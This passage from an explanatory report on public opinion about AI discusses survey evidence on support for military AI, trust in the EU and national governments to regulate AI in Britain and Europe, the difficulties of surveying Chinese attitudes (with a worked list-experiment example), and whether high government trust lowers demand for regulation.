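As expected, people with less trust in major powers were more supportive, but the link was tiny and only just distinguishable from zero. When Jungherr and colleagues looked at the three powers separately, trust in China had no clear link with support in any of the nine countries, including the United States and Taiwan.

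In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, people who distrusted Russia more were more supportive of military AI. Even in these four countries, support differed by only about 0.2 to 0.3 points between people with the lowest and highest trust in Russia. In the United States and Britain, people who trusted the United States more were more supportive, which may reflect confidence in the military that would use the technology rather than fear of a rival.

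People with more confidence in international rules were more supportive of military AI, although the researchers had expected people with little confidence to want it as protection. People who saw AI as risky were also more supportive, although the researchers had expected them to oppose military uses. One possible reason is the race argument. The researchers also suggest that people who see large risks may consider AI important.

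Another possible explanation is that some people agree with almost any statement, which would create positive links between support for military AI and belief in its risks, its benefits and the value of international rules. The study can't rule this out, and its results are only correlations.

The survey found that the fully autonomous lethal system had the least support in all nine countries. In Britain its average rating was 3.89, just under the middle of the scale. Moral opposition to lethal autonomy predicted lower support for this system, though it made no difference to the overall score. So a treaty restricted to autonomous killing would address the military use that people like least. But the study asked about approval of military AI, and someone who approves of a weapon today may still support an agreement in which every country gives it up.

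### What do Britons and Europeans think?

Britain and the EU countries differ from the United States mainly in having a second regulator that many people trust. In Pew's 2025 survey, 57% of Britons trusted their own country to regulate AI and 56% trusted the EU, although Britain left it in 2020. Germans trusted the two about equally, at 70% and 71%. Spaniards, Italians and Greeks trusted the EU more than their own country, and the gap was 16 points in Greece.

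EU rules may give Greeks who distrust their own government an option that Americans lack when they want regulation but distrust the federal government. The EU also has a comprehensive AI law, the AI Act, which took effect in stages from 2024, so some people may have been judging rules that already existed, though most probably knew little about them.

Trust in the EU to regulate AI varies with politics and education. In Germany, 43% of supporters of Alternative for Germany, a right-wing populist party, trusted the EU to do this, compared with 78% of other Germans. In Britain, 67% of people with education beyond secondary school trusted it, compared with 49% of those with less education. Right-wing populists in Europe also tend to trust the United States more than other Europeans do. If they won more elections, a European government might prefer to follow the United States on AI rather than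 the EU.

Trust in the EU is only indirect evidence of support for laws and treaties, because someone who trusts the EU to regulate well may think it already regulates enough, and someone who distrusts it may want stricter rules from another body. Lundgren and Tallberg's finding that Britons and Germans prefer rules proposed by governments is more direct evidence, but their experiment did not measure whether people expected China or the United States to keep an agreement.

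European leaders have begun to talk about slowing AI development together. The News International reports that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, supported a slowdown in a September speech and promised to work on AI safety with Canada, Britain and other allies. Pew's figures suggest that Canadians would be receptive to such an agreement. In 2025, 57% of them trusted the EU to regulate AI, while 33% trusted the United States. But an agreement among allies would not limit the two leading AI powers unless the United States joined and China accepted similar limits.

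### What can surveys tell us about China?

The Chinese public seems enthusiastic about AI. The Star's *Study* (2025) describes a United Nations Development Programme survey of 21 countries in which 83% of people in China said they trusted AI. More than six in ten people in developing countries believed that AI systems serve society's best interests, so China's result is high but fits a wider pattern of trust in those countries.

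Trust in AI differs from trust in the government to regulate it, and someone can trust today's products while fearing superintelligence. Neither Pew nor Public First included mainland China in the surveys described here, so their results show how foreigners see China but not whether Chinese people want stricter rules or cooperation with the United States.

Chinese answers to political questions also need more caution than answers from a democracy. People may worry that officials will see their answers, and may know which ones the government prefers. This would tend to inflate stated trust in the government, but its effect on questions about the United States is harder to predict because the official line changes with relations between the two countries. Online samples can also miss many older and rural people.

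Researchers can reduce the pressure on respondents with a **list experiment**. They give half the sample a list of, say, three harmless statements and ask only how many each person agrees with. The other half gets the same list plus a sensitive statement, such as "I trust the government to regulate AI." If the average is 1.5 for the short list and 2.1 for the long one, then about 60% agree with the sensitive statement, though nobody has revealed their own answer. This estimate is much less precise than one from a direct question, so the sample has to be large.

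Jungherr and colleagues found more support for military AI in China than in most of the other countries they surveyed. They asked for direct ratings, which political pressure can inflate in China, so the Chinese figure may be too high. But support was also high in Taiwan, where people can criticize their government freely, so political pressure isn't needed to explain support at that level.

### Do trusting publics want fewer rules?

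People who trust their government seem to want about as much AI regulation as people who don't, according to Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country survey. Perceived risk mattered much more.

The estimate compares people who see the same amount of risk, but trusting people tend to be more optimistic about AI, so a country with high trust might have less demand for rules because its people are less worried. India could be an example, but Pew didn't ask Indians how strict they wanted the rules.

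In all 50 US states, despite their political differences, more people worry that AI regulation will be too weak than that it will go too far, according to dev.ua's account of Stanford University's AI Index Report 2026. Australia would make a useful comparison, because its people were about as worried as Americans in 2025 but far more likely to trust their own country. If worry is the main reason people want rules, Australians should want them about as much as Americans do.
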